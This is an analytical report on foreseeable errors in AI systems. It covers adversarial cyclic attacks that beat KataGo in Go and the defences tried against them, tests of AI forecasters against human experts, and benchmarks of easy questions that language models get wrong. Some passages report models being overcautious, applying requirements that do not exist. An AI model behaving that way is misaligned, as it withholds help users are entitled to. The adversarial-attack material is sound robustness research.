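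For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final program beat all the attackers it had trained against. But after one more round of training, which brought its total computing power to 26% of that used for the defended program, the attacker won 90% of games. Its win rate fell against deeper search, to 59% at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Another attacker, trained without the intermediate versions and with only 5% of the defended program's computing power, won 81% of games at 512 visits but just 4% at 4,096. The defence therefore gave real protection against attackers trained with little computing power when the program also searched deeply. However, it made KataGo weaker in ordinary play, and the original version won 66% of games against the defended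 one when both used 4,096 visits.

For the third defence, the team trained a new program with a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each point on the board exchanges information only with its neighbours at each step. The new program uses a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The team estimates that it reaches the level of top humans at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, describes it as just short of superhuman. An attacker adapted to the new program won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits.

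The table shows the cyclic attacks that held up best against deep search. The third column gives the computing power used to train the attacker, including any earlier attacker it started from, as a share of that used to train the program. These shares are estimates by Tseng and colleagues, who put the figure for the original attack at 10% instead of 14%.

| Program attacked | Defence | Attacker's training as a share of the program's | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | Attacker's wins with deeper search |
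|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | none | 10% | 97% | 72% (10 million visits) |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 5 months of practice on rings | 13% | 47% | 17.5% (100,000 visits) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 1 year of practice on rings | 13% | 65% | 27% (65,536 visits) |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 1.4 years of practice on rings | 9% | 75% | 56% (65,536 visits) |
| KataGo after the arms race | nine rounds of attack and defence | 26% | 59% | 42% (65,536 visits) |
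| New program | vision transformer | 467% | not given | 78% (65,536 visits) |

The last row is weaker evidence than the others because the transformer program had little training and its attacker was trained mostly to beat KataGo. Adapting the attacker still took less computing power than training the program.

A later paper, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, presents ResTNet, which combines convolutional and transformer layers. ResTNet raised the win rate in full-size Go from 53.6% to 60.9% and, according to the paper's abstract, handles ring patterns better. According to Tseng and colleagues, an earlier version of the paper found the hybrid more robust on a set of ring positions but still vulnerable. A fixed set of positions is an easier test than an attacker trained against the new network, as KataGo's record shows.

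### Why the programs misjudge rings

Wu offers an explanation in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 blog post. In a convolutional network, information about a group has to travel from stone to stone. At each stone, the network can add that stone's liberties to the total coming from one side and pass the new total to the other. This gives the right count for a group shaped like a chain or a tree, because the process stops at the ends. In a ring, the total can keep circulating, so the network counts the same liberties repeatedly.

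Suppose KataGo has a ring of stones with 8 liberties, so the attacker needs 8 moves to capture it, while KataGo needs 10 moves to capture the stones around it. KataGo is losing this race and should defend. But if its count goes around the ring twice, it gets 16 liberties, evaluates the race as won, and plays elsewhere. The explanation thus predicts that KataGo will misjudge rings, and specifically that it will overestimate their safety.

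Wu also argues that training put little pressure on KataGo to correct the mistake. He estimates that large rings that are not already safe occur in fewer than 0.1% of natural games, so losing all of those games would lower KataGo's win rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. He was more than 70% confident that the network's structure and the lack of examples together were the main cause.

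Some of the evidence supports him. Breaking the ring in a misjudged position removes the error, even if the inner group remains surrounded. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed by one stone and found that the network's internal activity began to diverge strongly at one layer. Training the network on rings changed the activity at that layer in much the same way as breaking the ring did.

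The vision transformer loses to the same attack even though it doesn't need to pass information from neighbour to neighbour, which is evidence against convolution as part of the explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never face an opponent who builds rings on purpose. But a lack of examples can't be the whole cause. In the arms race, 18% of the program's practice games were against a ring-building attacker, and it still failed when the inner group had a slightly different shape, a difference people barely notice. The program seems to have learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning the general rule, which a human beginner can pick up from one explanation.

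### Whether KataGo is superhuman

The post that Wu commented on argues that there are probably no superhuman Go programs, because strong humans can beat the best ones. A commenter objected that the humans were using a strategy found by a program with roughly a tenth of KataGo's training effort. The post's author replied that chess players prepare with computers all the time, and that someone who beat the former world champion Magnus Carlsen with a computer's opening idea would still have won the game. The commenter thought the comparison had limits, and doubted that someone who could query a perfect simulation of Carlsen millions of times to find a flaw would deserve the credit.

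The author's better argument is that the flaws differ in kind. A computer would surely find weaknesses in Carlsen's play, but probably only a top grandmaster could exploit them. Beginners can understand the mistakes KataGo makes with rings.

Much of the disagreement is about what "superhuman" means. KataGo qualifies if the word means beating every human who plays normally, but not if it means that people can't reliably beat it by any legal means. Tseng and colleagues call a system *human-robust* if there is no point at which a person of ordinary skill could take over some of its decisions, without hindsight, and consistently do much better. None of the programs they tested meets this standard, since an amateur playing in KataGo's place could fend off their attacks virtually every time. Human-robustness is close to instrumental efficiency, except that in the test for human-robustness an all-knowing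 observer picks when the person steps in. KataGo can therefore fail this test even if nobody can yet predict when it will blunder.

KataGo's margin over professionals in ordinary play may also be smaller than its estimated rating suggests. In 2026 the Korean professional Shin Jin-seo reportedly beat it 2–1 with a two-stone head start, apparently without using a cyclic attack. Because Shin had a head start, the result is still consistent with KataGo being the stronger player.

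The claim that KataGo is efficient at Go would have failed a new test even with large rings excluded from the domain, because the gift attack doesn't use a ring. Excluding rings would be legitimate in that anyone can see a ring on the board, and it would remove very little of ordinary play. But an opponent who wants a ring can usually get one, so against that opponent it would exclude nearly every game.

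In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna (2024) compared KataGo with an exact solver on endgame puzzles to study where it falls short of perfect play. A move that loses to perfect play counts against KataGo's efficiency relative to humans only if some human could have found a better one.

### Chess programs

Arbital advises ordinary chess players, but not grandmasters with hours to think, to defer to a modern program. KataGo doesn't merit that deference in Go, even from ordinary players.

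The advice to ordinary chess players still seems sound. The best programs are now more than 800 Elo points ahead of the best human, which gives that human an expected score of 0.7% per game. The part about grandmasters may be out of date, because programs have become much stronger since Deep Blue. But a rating gap can't establish that it is, because KataGo was also rated far above the best human. Wang and colleagues attacked only Go programs, which they note may be unusually vulnerable, and they suggest trying their method on other games. Until someone has searched a leading chess program for weaknesses as hard as they searched KataGo, its record against humans is good evidence that it is strong but much weaker evidence that it is efficient.

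## Forecasting tournaments as a test of foreseeable bias

Researchers had to train an opponent to find KataGo's weakness, but foreseeable errors are easier to check for in forecasts of real events. Each of the system's probabilities can be compared with what happened, and often with skilled people's forecasts on the same question. Anyone with these records can test whether the system's estimates were off in a direction that those people could have predicted.

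### Scoring forecasts

The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecasts and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. A forecaster is *calibrated* if events given a probability of 80% happen 80% of the time, and likewise for every other probability.

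Suppose an AI assigns a probability of 80% to each of 100 independent events, and 90 of them happen. Luck is a poor explanation, because a calibrated forecaster would see 90 or more in fewer than 1% of such sets. The AI's Brier score is 0.9 × 0.2² + 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.10. Someone who notices the pattern can raise the AI's next 80% forecasts to 90% and, if the pattern continues, improve the score to 0.09. The AI's 80% forecasts are therefore foreseeably too low.

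A human rival who gave each event 70% would score 0.13. The AI would beat this rival and still not be efficient relative to anyone who knew its record, so winning a tournament does not establish efficiency. Reliably losing to a human forecaster, however, does show that an AI is not efficient relative to that forecaster. If it were, no use of the forecaster's predictions would improve the AI's expected score, including substituting them for its own.

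### The regression test

A regression can find foreseeable errors even in an AI that wins. It works with log-odds, L(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), which are 0 for a probability of 50%, 1.39 for 80% and 2.20 for 90%. Let A be the AI's forecast for a question, F the human forecast for the same question, and P the probability that the event happens given both. The regression finds the numbers a, b and c that best fit the outcomes in

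L(P) = a + b·L(A) + c·L(F)

If the AI is efficient relative to these humans, P equals A whatever the humans said. The intercept a is then 0, the AI's weight b is 1 and the humans' weight c is 0.

In the example above, the AI's 80% events happened 90% of the time. If its 20% events happen 10% of the time, the AI is too cautious in both directions, and the regression gives a = 0 and b = 2.20/1.39 ≈ 1.58. If its 20% events happen 36% of the time instead, its forecasts are too low throughout, and the regression gives a = 0.81 and b = 1. A positive c means the human forecast contains information the AI missed, so when the humans give a higher probability than the AI, an observer should expect the AI's forecast to be too low.

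An AI can pass this test and still be inefficient. It might be too optimistic about peace talks and too pessimistic about product launches, and the two errors could cancel out in the regression. Testers can add terms to the regression for topics they suspect, but they should check the result on new questions, since some topics will look biased by chance.

### Results against expert forecasters

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which a team of the ten best AI systems ("bots") competes with ten professional forecasters ("Pros"). On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to the actual outcome. The third column below converts the average score into a typical percentage difference between b and p. The results up to spring 2026 come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, and those for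 the summer come from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Season | Bots' average score against Pros | Probability given to the actual outcome, compared with Pros | 95% confidence interval for the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 (93 questions) | −20.0 | 18% lower | −28.6 to −11.4 |
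| Spring 2026 (99 questions) | −1.25 | 1% lower | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower | about −6.5 to 6 (inferred from p = 0.935) |

The Pros' clear wins in three of the first four seasons show that those bots were not efficient relative to them. In 2026 the gap became too small to distinguish from chance. The Pros' forecasts were closer to the outcome on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it, while the bots forecast in the last hour and a half. These differences matter for comparing skill but not for testing efficiency, which depends only on whether the Pros know something that would improve the bots' forecasts.

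The near-parity holds only for the best bots. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros.

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth (Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). The cup had hundreds of entrants but has only about fifty questions a season (Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*), so luck plays a large part in who wins. A month earlier, Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* described recent AI successes in tournaments as more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head contests. Its author works with Preseen, a company whose AI came third in the spring cup.

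ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and the other half are generated from data series such as share prices. In July 2026 the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the top system, by Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41), as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind (p-values between 0.14 and 0.16).

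Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first AI to do so. On 11 August it led 76.6 to 75.6 on an index where 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess, according to a reanalysis by the pseudonymous Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*. The human score comes from 39 superforecasters who forecast in a single round on 21 July 2024. Only 57 of their market questions and 521 of their data questions have been resolved. The AI systems answered different questions, most of them later, and the benchmark adjusts for the difference in difficulty.

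Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* pointed out that in April the superforecasters led the nearest AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. Their index then fell by 4.7 points, although their forecasts did not change, because the index also depends on the difficulty of the whole pool of questions. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objects that these superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams. That is a fair objection to a claim about the best humans. The institute had planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

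### Whether human forecasts still improve AI forecasts

The closest published version of the regression test compares an AI with market prices, which combine the judgment of many traders. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several AI agents search the news separately and a supervising agent resolves their disagreements. On 1,610 questions from heavily traded prediction markets, the system was slightly less accurate than the market price. A weighted average of the two, with about a third of the weight on the system and the rest on the price, was more accurate than either. If the price is 90% and the system's forecast is 60%, these weights give 80%, so anyone who sees the price should expect the system's forecast to be about 20 points too low.

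On ForecastBench, adding the market price did not improve the same system's forecasts. The system therefore passed this part of the test on one set of questions and failed it on another, which is the kind of mixed profile this report asks about. The pass is weaker evidence than the failure because it concerns only one human estimate per question, the market price, and the system may already have used that price, which ForecastBench provides to entrants.

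Good Judgment sees such copying as a flaw in the benchmark and cites an older model, GPT-4.5, whose forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Copying weakens the claim that an AI has good judgment of its own, but the AI can still be efficient, because people who know only the price can't correct forecasts that already use all the useful information in it.

Dominus calculates that 442 of 527 ForecastBench entries were significantly less accurate than the market price, and that none was demonstrably more accurate after a correction for running 527 tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to doing so. The calculation uses the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the one in the prompt, although Dominus calls it "the price they were shown". On the leaderboard, 204 of the 273 entries did no better than the estimated score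 of a forecaster who copied the older price. Users could have improved most of these systems' forecasts by using the market price instead.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found a similar gap for the averaged forecasts of several language models, whose Brier score was about twice the market's. Schoenegger and colleagues had earlier found such averages as accurate as a human crowd, but that crowd was made up of non-experts who forecast separately. Market traders have money at stake, react to each other and keep updating their forecasts. Averaged model forecasts can therefore be about as accurate as those of a panel of volunteers and still be predictably wrong relative to a market.

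AI forecasts can also improve on prices. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) found that a mixture of the market price and a language model's forecast best predicted whether companies would mention particular words in earnings calls. FutureSearch, the firm behind the AI that came fifth in the September cup, had gained 6% since June on a portfolio of $100,000 by betting where its AI disagreed with the market. Such profits suggest that the price was not efficient relative to the AI, but they don't show that the AI is efficient relative to the traders, because each can miss information that the other uses.

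*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a tournament in which models and human experts predicted how well new ventures would do. Combining the best expert with the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave a correlation of 0.67 with the actual ranking, lower than the model's own. But the researchers used simple rules for combining rankings, which can give a weak forecaster too much influence, so the result doesn't show that the expert's predictions should get no weight. Suppose an AI's errors have a variance of 1 and a human's independent errors have a variance of 4. The plain average of their estimates has an error variance of (1 + 4)/4 = 1.25, which is worse than the AI alone. Giving the human's estimate a weight of 0.2 and the AI's a weight of 0.8 reduces the variance to 0.8² × 1 + 0.2² × 4 = 0.8, which is better than the AI alone.

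### Question types on which AI forecasters do worse

AI systems reached the superforecasters' level on ForecastBench's data questions in May 2026, before they reached it on market questions. By July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that uses only data questions. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that these questions suit language models because they mostly require looking up data and working out how often similar events have happened. Market questions more often concern one-off events. The two types overlap, though, since one market question was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

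In the spring Metaculus tournament, the bots scored −2.51 against the Pros on 63 yes-or-no questions, −5.02 on 9 multiple-choice questions and 3.47 on numeric questions. Multiple-choice questions had also been their worst type in Q2 2025, at −32.9. Metaculus warns against giving these differences much credence, given how few multiple-choice questions there were in the spring.

A clearer pattern on ForecastBench is that the average AI entry does best relative to the market when the market price is near 50% and worst when it is near 0% or 100%. People can see the price before the outcome, so they know roughly when to distrust an average AI forecaster. Habitual hedging would produce this pattern, because a forecast of 15% scores worse on average than a correct price of 2%. But part of the pattern may arise because a price near 50% is easier to match.

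### Measured biases and their correction

Alur and colleagues did find that language models' forecasts are too close to 50%. An event with a true probability of 85% might get a forecast of 60%, and models often gave 95% to events that were already certain, on the grounds that something unexpected could happen. The researchers suspect that this comes from training on human ratings of the models' answers. They corrected it with *Platt scaling*, which replaces L(A) with a + b·L(A), the first two terms of the regression above. If a is 0 and b is greater than 1, this moves forecasts away from 50%.

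The researchers also found a bias in how models combine forecasts. When a language model read several agents' forecasts and chose a final number, it gave too much weight to outliers and did substantially worse than a plain average. It did better when they told it to look for disagreements between the agents and search for facts that would settle them.

A correction can stop working when the forecaster changes. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) applied Platt scaling to forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with access to news searches, and it made the Brier score 1.68% worse. The setups differ, so this doesn't prove that developers have trained the hedging away. But correcting these forecasts on the assumption that language models always hedge would have made them worse. *Tetlock Among the Machines* reports that AI forecasters are sometimes too confident,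 which is the opposite of hedging.

Yuan and colleagues also found that the model's forecasts contradict each other. When asked about each margin separately, it may give a candidate a higher chance of winning by at least 5% of the vote than of winning by at least 1%, which is impossible. If a model gives 60% to an event and 55% to the event not happening, someone who knows nothing about the subject can tell that the two forecasts are too high by 7.5 points on average, but not how much of the excess belongs to each.

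To correct such errors, they used another language model to write related questions for each original one, such as its opposite or a more general version. GPT-5.1 forecast each question separately. A much smaller model, trained on questions that had already been resolved, then read the related forecasts and their reasoning and revised the forecasts together. On 243 market questions and 1,344 data questions published between May and July 2026, the revisions improved the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138.

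Part of the gain may come from using more forecasts, since averaging ten runs on the same question improved the score by 6.6%. Adjusting the numbers until they no longer contradicted each other improved it by 2.8%, and using the small model without access to the reasoning improved it by 2.7%. The forecaster was therefore not efficient relative to someone with this procedure, even though the correcting model was small. A person without a trained model could also have found contradictions by asking the same question in two ways.

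### Leaked answers, few questions and chance

Researchers often test AI forecasters on past events so they don't have to wait for the outcomes. But the system may have seen the outcome in its training data or may find it in a search. Leaked answers make an AI look more accurate and push the human weight in the regression towards zero, which can make an inefficient system appear efficient. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, several papers that claim AI beats superforecasters rely on such tests. ForecastBench and Metaculus avoid the problem by asking about future events.

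Forecasting tests produce results slowly. Given the variation in the spring Metaculus tournament, it would take about 830 questions, rather than 99, for the confidence interval around a 1.25-point gap to exclude zero. Tournaments also favour questions that resolve within months, so they leave out long-range forecasts, where foreseeable errors should last longest.

Good Judgment also reports that before the US Federal Reserve's September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the probability of an interest rate cut at 100%, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s and that of an AI tested by the *Financial Times* fell below 90% before converging. The Fed did cut rates, but one event can't show that the AI's forecast was wrong, because events with a probability of 88% usually happen. The claim that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions would be stronger evidence,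 but it comes from a company that sells their forecasts.

Chance also limits how accurate any forecaster can be. If p is the probability of an event given everything that anyone could know, a forecast A has an expected Brier score of

p(1 − p) + (A − p)²

No forecaster can remove the first term, and nobody knows how large it is for world events. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* describes a 2010 study in which prediction markets on sports and film revenues had only 3–6% less error than simple statistical models, perhaps because little more was predictable. The post argues that sports are unusually random and gives about a 70% chance that AI forecasters will go far beyond the best humans. By its rough estimates, for an event that does happen, the best possible AI would move a market from 50% to between 54% and 62% on average.

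The second term is the only part that depends on the forecaster, and squaring makes it small. An AI whose forecasts are all 5 percentage points too low adds only 0.0025 to its Brier score, about a thirtieth of the superforecasters' 0.083 on their resolved market questions. Two forecasters can therefore have almost the same score even if one has a constant bias that anyone could correct. Checking calibration directly is a more sensitive test, but a 5-point bias still needs about 250 independent forecasts of 80% to reach two standard errors.

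## Easy questions that language models get wrong

Errors are easier to spot in answers to everyday questions than in forecasts. Researchers have known since at least 2024 that language models fail some questions that people find easy. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known example, from February 2026. Someone who wanted to wash their car asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

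### The car-wash question

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to models from 11 developers and had them choose between "walk" and "drive". On the first try, 11 of the 53 chose driving, the right answer. He then asked each model ten more times. Five models were right every time and 33 were wrong every time. The usual explanation for the wrong answer was that the distance was short and walking would save fuel. Two models from Perplexity gave a strange argument for driving on the first try, that walkers burn calories and producing food pollutes. One of them repeated this argument in all ten later runs but recommended walking.

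Wunderlich also had a survey company put the question to 10,000 people, of whom 71.5% chose driving. He writes that 48 of the 53 models did worse, but by his own scores the number is 46. He describes GPT-5, which answered correctly in 7 of 10 runs, as about as reliable as the average person. Ten runs are too few to establish this, since a model with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93% could plausibly get that score.

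Many people therefore get the question wrong too, but anyone who has read Wunderlich's results can predict that the models will get it wrong. Because there are only two options, they can also predict which answer the models will give.

### Why short distances lead to "walk"

Li and colleagues studied the error in seven models whose parameters are public, so they could calculate the probability of each answer instead of sampling answers. Their score for a question is

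s = ln P(walk) − ln P(drive)

which is positive if the model prefers walking. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, once for trips to a car wash and once for trips to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. If a model fully took into account that the car has to come along, its score for the car wash would be negative at every distance. In all seven models, the score instead fell with distance along much the same curve as for the coffee shop, but lower by a roughly constant amount δ:

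s(car wash) ≈ s(coffee shop) + δ

Depending on the model, δ was between −2.0 and −10.1. The purpose of the trip makes driving more likely, but a short distance can outweigh it. Six of the seven models preferred walking at 100 metres and switched to driving only between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. They made the same mistake when the task was to fill the tank at a petrol station 50 metres away or replace a flat tyre at a shop 80 metres away. Across the three scenarios, these six models got 9 of 108 questions right.

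The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving to the car wash at every distance. Its score also fell with distance, but its initial preference for walking was weak. Its score for a coffee shop 10 metres away was 0.9, and a shift of −2.5 lowers this to −1.6, or odds of about five to one for driving. Its correct answer is therefore poor evidence that it generally handles such requirements well. In Wunderlich's test, which also required a written reason, it was right in only one of ten runs.

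### The opposite error

Li and colleagues found that language models miss unstated requirements mainly when an object has to be at the destination, as in the car-wash question. On 142 questions with various unstated requirements, 14 models averaged 84.2% correct. They averaged 61.5% when an object had to be present and between 82% and 93% on the other kinds of requirement, such as that a shop offer the service needed.

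A model can also answer such a question correctly because it is too cautious. A model that always recommends driving gets the car-wash question right, but it will also recommend driving to someone who only wants to buy a gift card there. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of scenarios that differ by a minimal edit. In one pair, changing "couch", which is too heavy to carry, to "lamp" removes the requirement and reverses the choice that people prefer. The table gives the share of answers in which a model chose the option that the requirement would call for. A perfect score is 100% in the first column, where the requirement applies, and 0% in the second, where it has been removed.

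| | Requirement applies | Requirement does not apply | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 87 |

All ten models tested applied a nonexistent requirement more often than they overlooked a real one. Nine of the ten were worse than the human raters at telling whether a requirement was present. The human figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only scenarios on which at least four of five raters agreed.

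In 19 of the 100 pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 usually chose wrongly, each time by applying a requirement that did not exist. Someone who knew only the car-wash question would have predicted the opposite error. The direction of a model's errors can therefore be predictable in a narrow domain, such as errands that require bringing an object, but reverse in a slightly wider one.

### Impossible tasks with many numbers

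The car-wash question has a sensible answer, but *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests how models respond to impossible tasks that include numbers that suggest a calculation. Its benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 items of four kinds. An answer counts as correct only if it identifies the impossibility and does not supply the plan or calculation anyway. The averages in the table are over the 12 models tested.

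| Kind of trap | Items | Example | Average avoided | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing prerequisite | 195 | carrying sand in an open funnel | 22% | GPT-5.5, 52.8% |
| Unsuitable environment | 164 | navigating by compass in a strong magnetic field | 23% | Claude Opus 4.7, 45.7% |
| Impossible timing or biology | 301 | studying next week to raise the mark of a past exam | 31% | Claude Opus 4.7, 62.5% |
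| Broken rule | 485 | paying in a supermarket with amusement-park tokens | 31% | Claude Opus 4.7, 63.1% |

Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding 54.8% of the traps across all items. Eight of the 12 models avoided fewer than 30%, and the weakest, MiniMax M2.7, avoided 8.8%.

Wu and colleagues selected the questions for their difficulty, so these rates don't measure how often models make such mistakes in everyday use. They had one of four strong models attempt each candidate question, kept the questions it failed, and rewrote those it solved so that the trap was harder to see. If a model fails 20 of 1,000 candidate questions and a researcher keeps only those 20, the model's failure rate is 2% on the candidates and 100% on the benchmark. Wu and colleagues also give no human results, so we don't know how many people would miss the funnel among the distances, loads and transport fees in that question.

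Models avoided fewer traps in items that contained more numbers, and this held for each of the four kinds. But Wu and colleagues compared different items, which may also differ in other ways. *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay by the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell in The Yale Review, describes a better-controlled experiment in which researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to existing school mathematics problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. Their size doesn't affect the count, so the total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but a solver who subtracts the small ones gets 185. All the models tested did substantially worse when such details were added.

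### Noticing a trap and falling for it

Many of the wrong answers in SaliTrap came from models that had recognized the problem. GLM-5.1 noted early on that the task was impossible but went ahead with it anyway on 44.0% of the items, and it recognized the impossibility and refused on 27.1%. Wu and colleagues report that this model complied 86.2% of the time after recognizing a trap, but their calculation leaves out the cases in which it recognized the trap and refused. Including those cases lowers the figure to about 56% for GLM-5.1, and from 53% to about 17% for Claude Opus 4.7. A wrong answer with a warning is also less harmful than one without, because the user learns that something is wrong.

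Wu and colleagues tested whether the models knew the relevant facts by returning to the cases in which four models had noticed the trap but complied anyway. They removed the story and the numbers and asked only whether the central action was possible. The models answered correctly in 90% to 97% of these cases. The researchers conclude that the models have the knowledge but the framing of the task suppresses it. This is plausible for these cases, but the test doesn't cover answers in which a model never mentioned the problem and may have lacked the knowledge.

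Telling models to check first whether the task is possible raised GLM-5.1's score on SaliTrap from 25.9% to 57.4% and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 13.4% to 42.5%. But every item in SaliTrap is impossible, so the test cannot show whether the instruction also makes models reject possible tasks. Results from Li and colleagues give reason to suspect such side effects. One of their prompts raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9 points on questions with a hidden requirement but did not make it better at telling paired scenarios apart. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model they compared on the pairs showed an improvement.

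### How far the prompt changes the result

Two small studies by Heejin Jo, an independent researcher, show how strongly the instructions given with a question affect the answer. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question, with a distance of 100 metres, under six sets of instructions. Some included STAR, a scheme for answering job-interview questions by describing the situation, task, action and result. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) tested STAR on the next version, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

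| Model | Instructions before the question | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | none | 0 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | act as an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | adviser, with facts about the user and the parked car | 6 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | adviser, with STAR | 17 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | adviser, with STAR and the facts | 19 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | all of these, with further background | 20 of 20 |
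| Sonnet 4.6 | adviser, with STAR | 100 of 100 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | STAR within a long interview-coaching prompt | 0 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | the same, with a different user profile | 6 of 20 |

STAR helped Sonnet 4.5 more than the facts about the car did, probably because it made the model write down the goal before choosing. With STAR alone, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers, and as getting the person there in the three wrong ones.

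The long prompt contained the same scheme but also told the model to lead with specifics. Jo's explanation is that this instruction made the model commit to an answer before reasoning. In one trial with a similar prompt, the model first recommended walking, then worked out that the car had to be there and recommended driving. Jo did not test Sonnet 4.6 without instructions, so its perfect score may be partly due to the newer model as well as to STAR.

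Anyone predicting that a model will get a question wrong has to specify the instructions given with the question. The owner of a product with a fixed prompt can predict the error by testing the question under that prompt. An outsider who has tested the question only without the prompt may be wrong about how the product will answer.

### Collected errors and predicted errors

The person who first posted the car-wash question had no published theory to derive it from, and Wu and colleagues rewrote their questions until models failed. Both found real errors, but a search like this can find errors even if nobody could have predicted which questions models would get wrong.

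Tang (2026), in *BrainBench*, came somewhat closer to prediction by sorting known failures into 20 kinds and writing five questions for each. One question is whether to walk or sail to a repair dock to have a boat mended, and another is whether to google troubleshooting steps or phone the provider when the internet is down. The best of the eight models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning, answered 80.3% correctly, so expecting it to fail every question would have been wrong about four times out of five. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered 39.7% correctly. Tang calls the questions trivially easy for people but did not test them on people.

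A question's category partly predicted whether models would fail. Models averaged 40% on questions about objects that have to be present, one of the two hardest categories, and 95% on questions about exponential growth, the easiest. But the category in which the obvious action defeats its own purpose contained both a question that every model always got right and one that no model ever did. Each category also has only five questions. Tang states that each model answered every question ten times, but the totals of 300 answers per model imply three. Extended reasoning lowered GPT-5.4's score on physics misconceptions by 26.7 points, which is a difference of four answers out of 15.

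The scenario pairs of Li and colleagues are a fairer test because the researchers fixed the wording and the correct answers before showing them to any model, so they could not select pairs that models were known to fail. Models made fewer errors on these pairs than on SaliTrap, and most of those errors were in the opposite direction.

### Errors derived from the training objective

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues argued that to understand a language model, one should ask what problem its developers trained it to solve. That problem is predicting the next word in a text, and a system that is good at it should favour likely sequences of words, even in tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. The researchers therefore predicted that models would make more errors when the correct answer was an unlikely piece of text and when the task itself was rare.

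One of their tests used a simple cipher called rot-13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. Decoding it is mechanical, so a program that followed the rule would do equally well on any message. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when they were likely sequences of words, but only 13% when they were unlikely ones. Someone who knew the theory could have predicted which of two messages GPT-4 was more likely to get wrong without seeing it fail on either. The researchers also found it remarkable that a system trained to predict words can use such a cipher at all.

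In 2024 the same group tested whether the effect persisted in OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. The model did much better than earlier ones on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letters of words instead of the first. But it was still more accurate, and needed less reasoning, when the task was common or the text was likely.

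The theory also fits the car-wash question, because advice about short distances usually recommends walking. Tang gives much the same explanation for the failures in BrainBench. The theory less clearly predicts the excessive caution that Li and colleagues found. Training after the word-prediction stage may have made models more cautious, in which case a theory that covers only word prediction would miss some of their errors.

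### A small network with known weak spots

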